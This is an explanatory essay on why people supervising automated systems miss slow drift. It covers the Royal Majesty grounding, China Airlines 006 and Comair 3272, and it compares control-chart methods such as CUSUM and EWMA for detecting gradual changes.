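Suppose a check costs €2 of an operator's time, an unnoticed fault costs €10 an hour, and a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 hours. To minimize his total cost, he should check every 20 hours. If better equipment makes faults 100 times rarer, he should check every 200 hours, or about every eight days. His total cost falls from 20 cents an hour to 2, but the average fault now lasts 100 hours instead of 10 before he finds it. An investigator who saw only one such fault would probably call him complacent, even though he was checking as often as he should.

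The same difficulty affects the flight simulation. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 31 seconds and recognised every malfunction they saw would catch 32% of them, while someone who glanced every 13 seconds would catch about 75%. The experimenters had told participants to supervise the program, but also to focus on the other two tasks because the gauges were automated. Participants who glanced every half minute may have been following those instructions reasonably.

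People's behavior is harder to defend as sensible when the two constant programs are compared. The less reliable one missed seven malfunctions in every block, and the more reliable one missed two. By the formula, people with the less reliable program should have looked almost twice as often and caught almost twice the share of failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. The study had so few people at each level that it could have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that people responded more to the program's consistency than to its actual risk.

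The formula is also wrong for drift, because it assumes that a fault does the same harm every hour. If the hourly harm grows steadily, the total harm rises with the square of the delay in finding the fault, and the best interval between checks varies inversely with the cube root of the failure rate. Making such faults 100 times rarer then justifies checking about 4.6 times less often, not ten times as the formula implies. A caretaker who sets his rounds by his experience of sudden faults will therefore check for drift too rarely.

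The caretaker must also recognise the drift when he looks. A burst pipe is obvious to anyone, even days later, but a valve that is 62% open looks wrong only if he knows that it used to be 50% open under the same conditions. Longer gaps between checks make the change larger, but they also give him more time to forget the earlier reading.

Suppose the valve starts half open and opens by 1% of its travel every hour, and he checks it every 12 hours. He remembers the last position only to within 15 percentage points. At each check the valve has moved 12 points, too little for him to notice, so he takes the new position as normal. He makes four rounds without noticing anything, and the valve reaches its limit two hours after the fourth. If he had compared each reading with a written note of the original 50%, he would have noticed the drift on the second round, 26 hours before the valve reached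 its limit.

Each of those rounds also seems to confirm that the system is reliable, so a caretaker who sensibly checks less often after uneventful rounds will do so while the system is drifting.

### Taking back control and planting failures

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

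Giving the task back to the person for a while works better. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested three groups over three half-hour sessions. One group monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. People in another group did so only if they had been missing too many failures. A third group left the gauges to the program throughout.

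The figures in Morrison's collection come from eighteen people tested in this way. All three groups caught about 35% of the program's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the program took over again, the two groups that had been given a chance to monitor by hand caught about 62%. Experienced pilots improved as well. The benefit faded with time, but in another experiment a second ten-minute spell of manual monitoring, half an hour after the first, restored it.

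It is unclear why this works. Monitoring by hand may teach people how the gauges behave, as practice at the joystick did for Kessel and Wickens's students. It may also just remind them that malfunctions are common, because for ten minutes they have to handle every malfunction rather than only the few that the program misses. If the benefit comes mostly from the reminder, it could be much smaller in a plant where ten minutes of manual control would normally contain no fault.

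When operators take back manual control of the gauges, they lose the help that automation gives them with other tasks. In another experiment in the collection, automating the gauges improved performance on the other two tasks by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although this benefit shrank with practice. Switching too often may also hurt performance. When people could hand the tracking task to the computer for two minutes at a time, those with more switches performed worse. These results were preliminary, and the effect appeared smaller when people chose when to switch than when the computer did.

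A period of manual control might also help people notice drift inside a control loop, though these experiments did not test this. If the caretaker sets the valve by hand, he learns how far open it must be to keep the water at 55 degrees, but he still needs a record of last month's position to compare it with.

Managers could plant false failures to keep operators alert. The closest evidence for this comes from people using a diagnostic aid for a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier studies in which 21% to 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most had not properly checked the diagnosis against other information. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more inclined to rely on it without checking.

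In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, a failure of the automated aid changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable service did. This suggests that an occasional planted failure could offset the effect of a long run of normal operation. But some participants seem to have looked at information that contradicted the aid without taking it in, so getting people to check more often would not prevent every error.

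By the earlier formula, if a real fault occurs once a year and a manager plants one every month, the caretaker has reason to check about 3.6 times as often, provided that missing a planted fault is as bad for him as missing a real one. The extra checks take time, and he may begin to dismiss real faults as tests.

A planted fault also has to resemble the real one. If the manager suddenly sets the valve reading to 90%, the test shows whether the caretaker looks at the panel, but not whether he would notice that the valve has been creeping open since last week. To test that, the manager would have to add a slow false drift to the reading for days, and during that time the false reading could hide a real drift.

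## Three accidents in which a slow departure went unnoticed

People in experiments usually suspect that something will go wrong, but crews in ordinary service do not. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has reported on a ship and two aircraft that slowly got into trouble while the autopilot was on. In each case, the crew did not realise how serious the problem was until very late.

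### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground about 10 nautical miles (19 km) east of Nantucket Island. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

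The ship took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose. Apart from a brief recovery at 13:09, the signal never returned. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and measured speed. The estimate did not account for wind or current, and a wind from the east-northeast was pushing the ship west-southwest.

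The NTSB says the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, apparently counting from departure. The signal first failed about 33.5 hours before the grounding, and the ship drifted 17 miles in that time, an average of about half a mile an hour. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have created a current of 0.32 miles an hour, enough to explain nearly 11 of the 17 miles. Wind pushing on the ship's tall sides would have added to the drift. The ship averaged almost 19 knots, so it moved about one mile sideways for every 37 miles forward.

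### Many checks, one source

The autopilot kept the ship's estimated position close to the planned track. The ship's master later testified that the displays had shown the ship within 200 metres of its track. The receiver was giving the autopilot a wrong position, just as the drifting thermometer gave the caretaker's controller a wrong temperature.

The autopilot checked for bad position data by comparing the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate, and it sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But after the cable came loose, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly.

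The alarm's baseline also moved, because the autopilot reset its own estimate to the receiver's position whenever the two were close enough. A sudden jump of more than 200 metres would set off the alarm, but an error that grew by a few metres between comparisons could go undetected each time. The alarm could therefore have missed a slow drift even if the two estimates had come from separate instruments.

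The receiver did mark its data as invalid. Its maker, Raytheon, assumed that any equipment using the data would check for this mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check, because the company expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields, stop sending, or repeat the same position. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to indicate that a receiver was using dead reckoning.

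Every hour, the officers copied the ship's coordinates from the GPS receiver and plotted them on a paper chart. The master regularly compared the chart with the map on the radar display. The map used the same GPS data, so what looked like a careful cross-check could not reveal an error in that data.

The receiver's warnings were easy to miss. The receiver chirped for one second, then showed "SOL" and "DR" in much smaller characters than those used for the position. It was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a loud external alarm.

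The officers had often seen those letters during brief signal problems that they called chopping. Chopping made the radar map jump and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. When that happened, the officers would switch to a simpler steering mode, which corrected for drift using the sideways speed measured by the ship's log. On this voyage the map never jumped, so they had no apparent reason to switch.

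### Cues from outside the receiver

The table shows roughly how far off course the ship was when other evidence became available, assuming it drifted steadily. The fishermen saw a cruise ship about 16 miles west of the Boston shipping lanes, which supports this assumption.

| Time on 10 June | Estimated error (miles) | Cue | Crew's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 14.3 | Position from Loran-C, a radio navigation system | Chief officer recalled a difference of about 1 mile |
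| 19:20 | 15.4 | A buoy passes on the left | Chief officer took it for the buoy at the entrance to the lanes |
| 20:30 | 16.0 | A yellow light, then several high red lights | Second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
| 20:42 | 16.1 | Fishermen call a cruise ship by radio | No check of position |
| 21:45 | 16.7 | The next buoy in the lanes has not appeared | Second officer told the master he had seen it |
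| Soon after 22:10 | 16.9 | Blue and white water ahead | Second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

Comparing GPS with Loran-C could have revealed the error on the first afternoon. The officers expected the two systems to agree to within a mile near Bermuda, and the drift would have exceeded that after about two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that the Loran-C position was about a mile southeast of the GPS position. If Loran-C was working properly, its position should have been about 14 miles west-southwest of the GPS position. The NTSB found that Loran-C was correct where the ship ran aground and concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.

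The chief officer had probably detected a buoy that marks a wreck, about 15 miles west-southwest of the entrance buoy he expected. By coincidence, the ship was off course by almost the same distance in the same direction, so the wrong buoy appeared on the radar where the right one should have been. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. He told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, but not that he had identified it only by radar.

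Other instruments could have helped. The crew had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of 0 metres. The usual setting of 3 metres would have given up to 40 minutes' warning. The one radar in use was set to a range of 6 miles, too short to show Nantucket. Since the first afternoon, a machine at the back of the bridge that logged course and speed from the GPS data had been recording a constant 12.7 knots and an impossible pair of alternating courses.

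At about 22:20 the ship swerved, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the other radar and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

### Slow drift or poor watchkeeping?

Poor watchkeeping explains the last two hours better than slow drift does. A missing buoy and breaking water are clear cues, and the red lights were on radio towers that ships in the lanes cannot normally see. The second officer told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, since he had slept about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more before this one. It blamed the accident on his failure to act, overreliance on automation, poor training, and deficient equipment and procedures.

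The error began when the signal was suddenly lost and no loud, continuous alarm sounded. Such an alarm would have alerted the officers within an hour of leaving port.

Slow drift best explains why the error went unnoticed for the roughly 30 hours in between. There were no landmarks in the open ocean, and because the error grew by half a mile an hour, the displayed position never jumped. If it had suddenly moved by 17 miles, the officers would have recognised the kind of failure they knew.

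They also had reason to trust the equipment, which had been reliable for more than three years. The NTSB cited the complacency experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that navigators might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision too as the next stage of development.

In August 1995 the NTSB issued five urgent recommendations, asking maritime organisations and manufacturers to tell ship operators about the accident and encourage them to look for ways their own bridge systems could fail. The recipients acted on all five.

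In 1997 the NTSB asked the US Coast Guard to propose international rules requiring bridge systems to use several independent position receivers, compare them, and alert the crew to invalid data or large differences. It asked Raytheon to make its alarms continue until someone silenced them, and the ship's owner to train its officers formally and have them check positions against more than one source. By then, STN Atlas had begun updating its software to a newer data standard and taking steps to exclude receivers that could switch to dead reckoning from its systems. The NTSB expected a draft international performance standard for integrated bridges to take effect by about 1999.

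### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, with 274 people on board. Its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing thrust. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to the right and tended to roll the aircraft the same way.

Pilots normally correct for this with the rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it could correct only with the control surfaces on the wings, by turning the control wheel up to about 23 degrees. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986) traces the wheel's movement from flight recorder data. The airspeeds at 10:13:43 and 10:13:58 below are interpolated.

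| Time | Airspeed (knots) | Control wheel (degrees left) | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | 251 | 0 | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 250 | 7 | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 243 | 20 | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | About 236 | 22.9 (limit) | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 233 | About 22.9 | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 225 | 22 | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 221 | 20 | 64° right |

For two and a half minutes, the wheel turned further left while the wings stayed within about 3.5 degrees of level. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. Fifteen seconds after the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft passed through level and began to bank right.

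The autopilot's corrections became weaker as the aircraft slowed, whereas the caretaker's valve kept its full effect over its remaining travel. The force from a control surface depends on the square of the airspeed, so the same wheel angle produced about a fifth less force at 225 knots than at 251. Countering the engine failure without the rudder also made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it further.

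Both pilots could have seen the wheel move. In its training manual, Boeing told pilots to adjust the rudder after an engine failure until the wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot. The captain applied no rudder. According to the NTSB, he did not regularly check the wheel, and his hands were not on it.

The captain did notice the airspeed falling, by about a quarter of a knot per second. He used the autopilot to lower the nose and watched the airspeed indicator to see the effect, but missed the growing bank on the attitude indicator beside it. The first officer was on the radio, asking for permission to descend. When he looked up, he saw a slight bank and told the captain.

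The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster, when the aircraft was already banked 64 degrees. Within about four seconds the wheel returned to centre, which removed the autopilot's correction. The wheel then turned as far as 59 degrees to the right, the direction the aircraft was rolling, before turning back to the left.

The aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, rolled all the way over and pitched almost 70 degrees nose down. Once in cloud, the pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed, but the NTSB concluded that the pilots were disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, below the cloud, and landed in San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured, and parts of the tail had broken off.

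### What the autopilot hid from the captain

The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Misdirected attention is consistent with what happened in the last 52 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, when the attitude indicator clearly showed a growing bank to the right. For the first 35 of those seconds, the aircraft rolled at an average of about 0.7 degrees a second. That was not much slower than the soft roll in Beringer and Harris's simulator, where most pilots disconnected the autopilot sooner.

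Fatigue may have played a larger part than the NTSB allowed. It was 2:14 in the morning in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain usually went to sleep, and he had slept only about two hours during the flight. The NTSB argued that he was alert to the situation as it developed, and that the first officer had performed well despite less time off duty. But a tired person can follow one instrument closely while neglecting the others, and one pilot's performance is weak evidence of another's condition. In Code7700's *Case Study China Airlines 006*, a pilot also questions the decision not to count jet lag as a cause, because he finds it hard to believe that two experienced pilots could otherwise have missed so much.

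The slow build-up explains why the aircraft seemed stable for two and a half minutes, and why the captain did not know how much correction it needed when he took over. But he knew that an engine had failed and had learned how that would affect the controls. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued without losing control. The hidden correction made the accident possible, but the captain's fixation on airspeed better explains why he did not prevent it.

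The NTSB made no new recommendations. It urged the FAA to finish developing a training programme on crew coordination that the NTSB had already recommended. It thought recommendations on jet lag would be premature because NASA was still studying the subject.

### Comair flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, a Comair Embraer EMB-120 was approaching Detroit in icing conditions. It was in a left turn at 4,000 feet when the autopilot disconnected, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1999). The aircraft rolled nearly upside down and dived into the ground, killing all 29 people on board.

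The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) found that a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the aircraft's lifting surfaces. Ice reduces lift and increases drag, so an aircraft needs more speed to fly safely. This one was flying near the lower end of its speed range with its flaps retracted, which left little margin.

The ice also created a growing tendency to roll, which the autopilot countered by moving the controls. As on the China Airlines flight, the clues were the control wheel and the airspeed, both in front of the pilots. But the turn may have disguised the problem, because the pilots expected the plane to bank left.

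Unlike the China Airlines captain, the Comair pilots did not choose when to take over. According to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, the autopilot disconnected automatically before the loss of control. When an autopilot disconnects, it stops applying its correction, and the pilots have to supply that correction at once, even if they did not know the aircraft needed one.

Slow drift is a weaker explanation here than missing safety rules. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named three failures by the FAA: its certification standards for flight in ice were inadequate, it had not ensured that US airlines used an approved de-icing procedure, and it had not required adequate minimum speeds for icing conditions. The NTSB listed the pilots' decision to fly so slowly with the flaps retracted as a contributing factor, but did not mention their monitoring. More speed would have given them a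 greater margin whether or not they noticed the wheel. The autopilot's corrections help explain why control was lost so abruptly, but not why the aircraft was flying so slowly with ice on its wings.

The NTSB issued four recommendations before its final report, and the FAA responded with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order. The final report made further recommendations to the FAA and NASA on de-icing procedures, airspeed and flap settings, stall warnings, the use of autopilots in ice, certification and research. The NTSB had already made recommendations after other autopilot-related losses of control.

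### A false position and a hidden correction

On the Royal Majesty, the position reference itself drifted. The autopilot steered accurately to a false position, so its steering movements showed no sign of the error. The crew could have detected it only from evidence outside the control loop, such as Loran-C, a depth reading or a correctly identified buoy.

On the two aircraft, the autopilot countered a real disturbance, and the control wheel showed how much it was correcting. Taking over was also far more dangerous than on the Royal Majesty, where switching to manual steering came too late to help but did no harm. On each aircraft, disconnecting the autopilot removed a correction that was still partly countering the roll.

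## Control charts that add up small deviations

On both aircraft, the turning control wheel showed the hidden correction, but only to a pilot who looked at it. A program could have checked the wheel several times a second for the whole flight. Bainbridge had recommended that kind of automatic monitoring in 1983, and by then factories had been using suitable rules in control charts for decades. A control chart plots a process measure and applies a statistical rule for when to raise an alarm. Some of these rules can detect a small, lasting change that no single reading reveals.

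### Three rules applied to one valve

Every chart needs a baseline, usually the average and standard deviation of the measure while the process is running well. The program converts each new reading into z, the number of standard deviations it is from that average.

The Shewhart chart, which the physicist Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, raises an alarm when a single point falls more than three standard deviations from the average. Earlier points do not affect the alarm.

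The CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The chart raises an alarm when its running total, S, exceeds a limit h. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, only deviations larger than the allowance k add to the total. Gai used the same arithmetic to model his observers, including the reset at zero and a second total for downward changes, but a program keeps its total through a break, while a person may forget it.

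The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent readings more weight than old ones:

E = (1 − λ) × previous E + λ × z

The EWMA chart raises an alarm when E goes beyond ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)), where L sets how strict the chart is. A small λ gives more weight to past samples. *Control charts*, a page on the EWMA from the Senegalese standards body ASN, describes the method as worthwhile where samples are slow or expensive to collect, or where safety is at stake.

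The caretaker can try all three on exchanger B, which was fouling while its histogram looked the same as its neighbour's. Suppose its valve averaged 48% open at 3 a.m. when the exchanger was clean, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The CUSUM below uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. The EWMA uses λ = 0.133 and L = 2.856, so its limit is 0.76.

| Night | Valve open | z | CUSUM total | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
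| 1 | 48% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 47% | −1 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 49% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 48% | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 49% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 49% | 1 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 50% | 2 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 51% | 3 | 6.5 (alarm) | 0.99 (alarm) |
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 8.0 | 1.12 |
| 11 | 52% | 4 | 11.5 | 1.50 |

The Shewhart chart raises its alarm on night 11, not night 9, because the night 9 reading is on the limit rather than beyond it. Exchanger A, whose readings vary more from night to night, causes no alarm. If its clean record averaged 49.5% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, its CUSUM total never rises above 1.3.

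### How long a chart takes to raise an alarm

Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the average number of samples a chart takes before it raises an alarm. It should be long while the process is on target and short after a change. On a Shewhart chart with bell-shaped noise, 0.27% of points fall outside the limits by chance, so a false alarm occurs about once in 370 samples. After a shift of one standard deviation, 2.3% of points fall outside, and the average wait for an alarm is 44 samples.

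The table's run lengths for the Shewhart chart and the CUSUM come from JMP, which makes statistics software. The figures for the two EWMAs, which Lucas and Saccucci published in 1990, come from *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for a program that calculates run lengths.

| Constant shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.03) | EWMA (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
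| None | 370 | 465 | 480 | 499 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | 74 | 254 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 | 88 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 17.3 |

The CUSUM detects shifts of 0.5 and 1 about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, even though it raises fewer false alarms. With a shift of 1, each sample adds an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total, which reaches the limit of 5 after about ten samples. With a shift of 0.5, the average addition is zero, so the total reaches the limit only through runs of high readings, and detection takes longer, at 38 samples.

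The Shewhart chart detects a shift sooner than the EWMA chart only when the shift is large. After a shift of 3 standard deviations, half of all points fall outside the Shewhart limits, so the chart takes two samples on average to detect it, compared with four for an EWMA chart with λ = 0.03.

The usual rule sets k to half the shift that the user most wants to catch (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*, university lecture slides). For that shift, no other chart with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter run length. But drift has no single size, so the rule gives no obvious value of k for it.

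### A drift of 0.02 standard deviations a sample

Suppose the average starts on target and then rises by 0.02 standard deviations with every sample. If there were no noise, the CUSUM total would stay at zero for the first 25 samples, because the deviation would not yet exceed k. After m more samples it would be

0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + m) = 0.01 × m × (m + 1)

This first exceeds 5 when m is 22, so the alarm comes at sample 47. The average has then moved by 0.94 standard deviations.

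Without noise, a Shewhart chart would take 151 samples to raise an alarm, but noise pushes a point over the limit much sooner. The chance of an alarm on any one sample rises from 0.27% at the start to 2.3% at sample 50 and 3.6% at sample 60. Multiplying the chances of no alarm on each sample gives a 51% chance of no alarm after 58 samples and just under 50% after 59, so the median time to the first alarm is 59 samples.

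That comparison slightly understates the CUSUM's speed, because noise makes it signal sooner as well. Chance runs of high readings often leave its total above zero by the time the drift is large enough to add to it. Knoth reproduces a published run length of 35.2 samples for a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 at this rate of drift, where the calculation without noise gives 41. For k = 0.5 and a slightly higher limit of 5.62, the published averages are 61.8 samples at a drift of 0.01 and 21.6 at 0.05. Interpolating between them gives about 39 at 0.02, and a limit of 5 would give a slightly lower average.

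Aerne, Champ and Rigdon compared several charts in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991). Interpolating between their results, which Knoth reproduces, gives about 61 samples to detect the drift with a Shewhart chart and about 35 with an EWMA chart (λ = 0.133), when each chart has a false alarm every 465 samples.

Adding up deviations therefore makes the alarm about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast for this drift, but about four times as fast for a constant shift of 0.5 or 1. The gain is smaller for drift because a continuing drift soon grows large enough for single points on a Shewhart chart to reveal it, while a small constant shift stays just as hard to catch. At a drift of one standard deviation per sample, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster than the EWMA.

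When drift is very slow, an alarm is weak evidence of it, because the chart would probably have raised a false alarm almost as soon without the drift. Gan published run lengths in 1991 for an EWMA chart with λ = 0.047 and a false alarm every 500 samples. With a drift of 0.0001 standard deviations per sample, the chart took 424 samples on average to raise an alarm.

The remedy is to chart averages. The average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the noise of a single reading, and the drift adds up over 100 readings between one batch and the next. The drift per batch is therefore 0.1 of the standard deviation of the batch averages, a thousand times the old value per reading. At that rate, Gan's chart raises an alarm after 15.3 batches, or about 1,530 readings, when the average has moved by only 0.15 of a single reading's standard deviation. False alarms come once in 50,000 readings.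 A plant that has to detect both burst pipes and limescale needs at least two charts of the same signal, one much slower than the other.

### Charts that adapt to the size of the change

The choice of k also matters for drift. These run lengths, from a 2009 comparison by Zou and colleagues, are for three CUSUMs that each give a false alarm about every 1,730 samples.

| Drift per sample | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 |
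|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 |

A small allowance is better for slow drift, and a poor choice can increase detection delay by up to about 37%. An adaptive CUSUM avoids this choice by estimating the size of the change as the data come in.

*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (Parakulum and Li, 2025) presents a CUSUM chart for the times between events in two related processes, such as the failures of two components on the same circuit board. Earlier methods required waiting until both components had failed. A Shewhart chart from 2023 removed that wait but used only the latest observation. The new chart converts each waiting time into a number that averages 1 under normal conditions, then accumulates evidence that the average has changed. It clearly outperformed the Shewhart chart in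 nearly all the paper's simulations.

Their method adapts to the size of the change but keeps the baseline fixed. They assume the user knows the distribution under normal conditions or can estimate it accurately from a training set collected beforehand. They also model the change as a single lasting jump, so their results don't show how well the chart would detect a gradual drift.

### Samples that resemble the last one

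All these run lengths depend on each sample's noise being independent of the last, but a valve that is 2 points high now will probably still be high in a minute. Statisticians call such data autocorrelated. Suppose each deviation is half the previous one plus fresh noise. The variance of a long sum is then three times as large as with independent readings, so the CUSUM total crosses its limit far more often. A rough calculation suggests the average gap between false alarms would be a few dozen samples at most, when the user expects 465.

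Alwan and Roberts showed in 1988 that control charts designed for independent data cannot be applied unchanged to a series in which readings depend on earlier ones, according to *On Control Charts for Monitoring the Variance of a Time Series* (Lazariv, Schmid and Zabolotska, 2012). Alwan and Roberts proposed forecasting each reading from the earlier ones and charting the forecast errors, which are independent if the forecasting model is right.

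But like the predictor in Gai's model, the forecasts follow part of the change, which makes it harder to detect. In the example above, a shift of one standard deviation appears as a shift of only 0.58 standard deviations in the forecast errors. If each deviation were nine tenths of the previous one, it would appear as 0.23, and by JMP's figures the CUSUM would need more than 139 samples to detect it. A cruder solution is to read the valve only at 3 a.m., since readings a day apart may be close enough to independent for an ordinary chart.

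### Too many alarms

At a rate of one false alarm every 465 samples, a plant with 200 such charts, each taking a reading every hour, would have about ten false alarms a day. If one real drift begins each month, the operators will deal with some 300 false alarms for every real one, and they may reasonably start to ignore all alarms.

SigmaXL, a software maker, says in its guide *Average Run Length (ARL)* that adding tests to a Shewhart chart helps detect small shifts but causes frequent false alarms. One popular test raises an alarm when four out of five consecutive points lie more than one standard deviation from the center line on the same side. In *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables*, Quesenberry found it a good general-purpose test, though the EWMA and CUSUM were more sensitive.

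Raising the limit of a CUSUM makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only slightly. According to figures that Knoth reproduces, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm every 168 samples and catches a shift of one standard deviation in 8.4 samples. A limit of 5 gives a false alarm every 465 samples and catches the same shift in 10.4. Each further unit nearly triples the gap between false alarms but adds only about two samples to the delay. With a limit of 10, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in roughly 70,000 samples, or about one a fortnight for the whole plant. A shift of one standard deviation would take about 20 samples to catch, and by the noise-free calculation the drift of 0.02 would take 57 instead of 47.

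That delay is usually acceptable in a plant where slow drift is the concern. The false-alarm figure is less certain because it depends on the noise being normally distributed and the baseline being exactly right.

### Charting the wrong variable

The caretaker could catch the fouling by applying a CUSUM to the valve position, provided that it allowed for the morning peaks. A CUSUM of the control error, which ought to be zero, would produce almost nothing but false alarms for 50 hours, because the average error while the exchanger fouls is only about 0.04 standard deviations of the thermometer's noise, far below an allowance of 0.5.

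If the thermometer itself drifts, the useful variable to chart is the difference between two independent thermometers. The two positions that the Royal Majesty's autopilot compared were not independent, so a chart of their difference would have stayed almost flat.

Detecting a sticking valve requires a chart of the spread, because the average stays on target. Lazariv and colleagues describe a CUSUM that adds up z² instead of z. The allowance for detecting a 50% rise in the standard deviation is 1.46. In normal running, the average of z² is 1, so the total tends to fall back to zero. If the standard deviation rises by 50%, the average of z² becomes 2.25 and the total grows by about 0.8 per sample.

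### When the program's baseline moves

Software can also recalculate its baseline from recent data, so the user doesn't have to update it by hand. But the program can then miss slow drift, like the caretaker who compares each week with the one before.

Suppose that a program measures each reading against the average of the previous w readings. If the signal drifts by s per sample, that average lags behind the current level by

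s × (w + 1)/2

When a CUSUM measures deviations from a moving average of recent readings, the gap between the signal and that average stays constant however far the signal drifts, as it does for an observer whose baseline moves. With a drift of 0.02 standard deviations per reading and a window of 24 readings, the gap is 0.25 standard deviations. This is less than the CUSUM's allowance of 0.5, so without noise the total would stay at zero. The same is true at this drift rate for any window shorter than 49 readings.

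Noise would still cause an alarm eventually. JMP gives a wait of 139 samples for a constant shift of 0.25, and by then the process would have drifted by 2.8 standard deviations. The true wait is probably longer, because the chance deviations that raise the total also enter the rolling average, which later lowers the total. A program with a fixed baseline would have raised the alarm about 100 samples earlier.

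The same program would catch a sudden step of 2 standard deviations on the fourth sample, again ignoring noise. A manager who tested it with sudden faults would conclude it worked well. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had the same flaw.

The remedy is a fixed reference, which the program never updates on its own. The caretaker would store the readings from the month after the plumber last cleaned the exchanger and compare all later readings with them.

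A fixed reference has to be accurate. SigmaXL notes that its run lengths assume the average and standard deviation are known, which is unlikely in practice. If the caretaker estimates the average from 16 readings, the estimate will typically be off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The CUSUM adds up that error as it would a real shift, so false alarms come about every 139 samples instead of every 465.

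The reference also goes out of date when normal conditions change. In winter the incoming water is colder, so the valve has to open further even if the exchanger is clean. If that moves the valve by 2 standard deviations, the CUSUM total rises by 1.5 a night and passes 5 on the fourth night. If the caretaker resets the total without updating the reference, he will get another alarm about every four nights until spring.

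He could instead measure the temperature of the incoming water, use the clean month to work out how it affects the valve, and chart only the part of the valve reading that temperature does not explain. This needs a clean record that covers both cold and warm days. After a permanent change, such as a new boiler, he has to set a new reference. But he may also reset it whenever the alarms become annoying, which would move the baseline by hand. He can guard against this by writing down the reason for each change and keeping a second chart, with a higher limit, against the original reference.

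### What the caretaker still has to do

Someone has to choose what to chart, which readings count as normal and how strict the rule should be. Mohammad Taheri, Terse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating usability of MSstatsQC software*, watched four researchers do this with a program that charts the performance of laboratory instruments for measuring proteins. The researchers knew about quality control but had not used the program before. All four completed the questions about reading control charts, although one found parts of the task confusing. They did worse at setup, where none of them realised that the experimenters had supplied a data file in the wrong format. A chart can look normal even when the data behind it are wrong, though four people are too few to estimate how often users would miss such an error.

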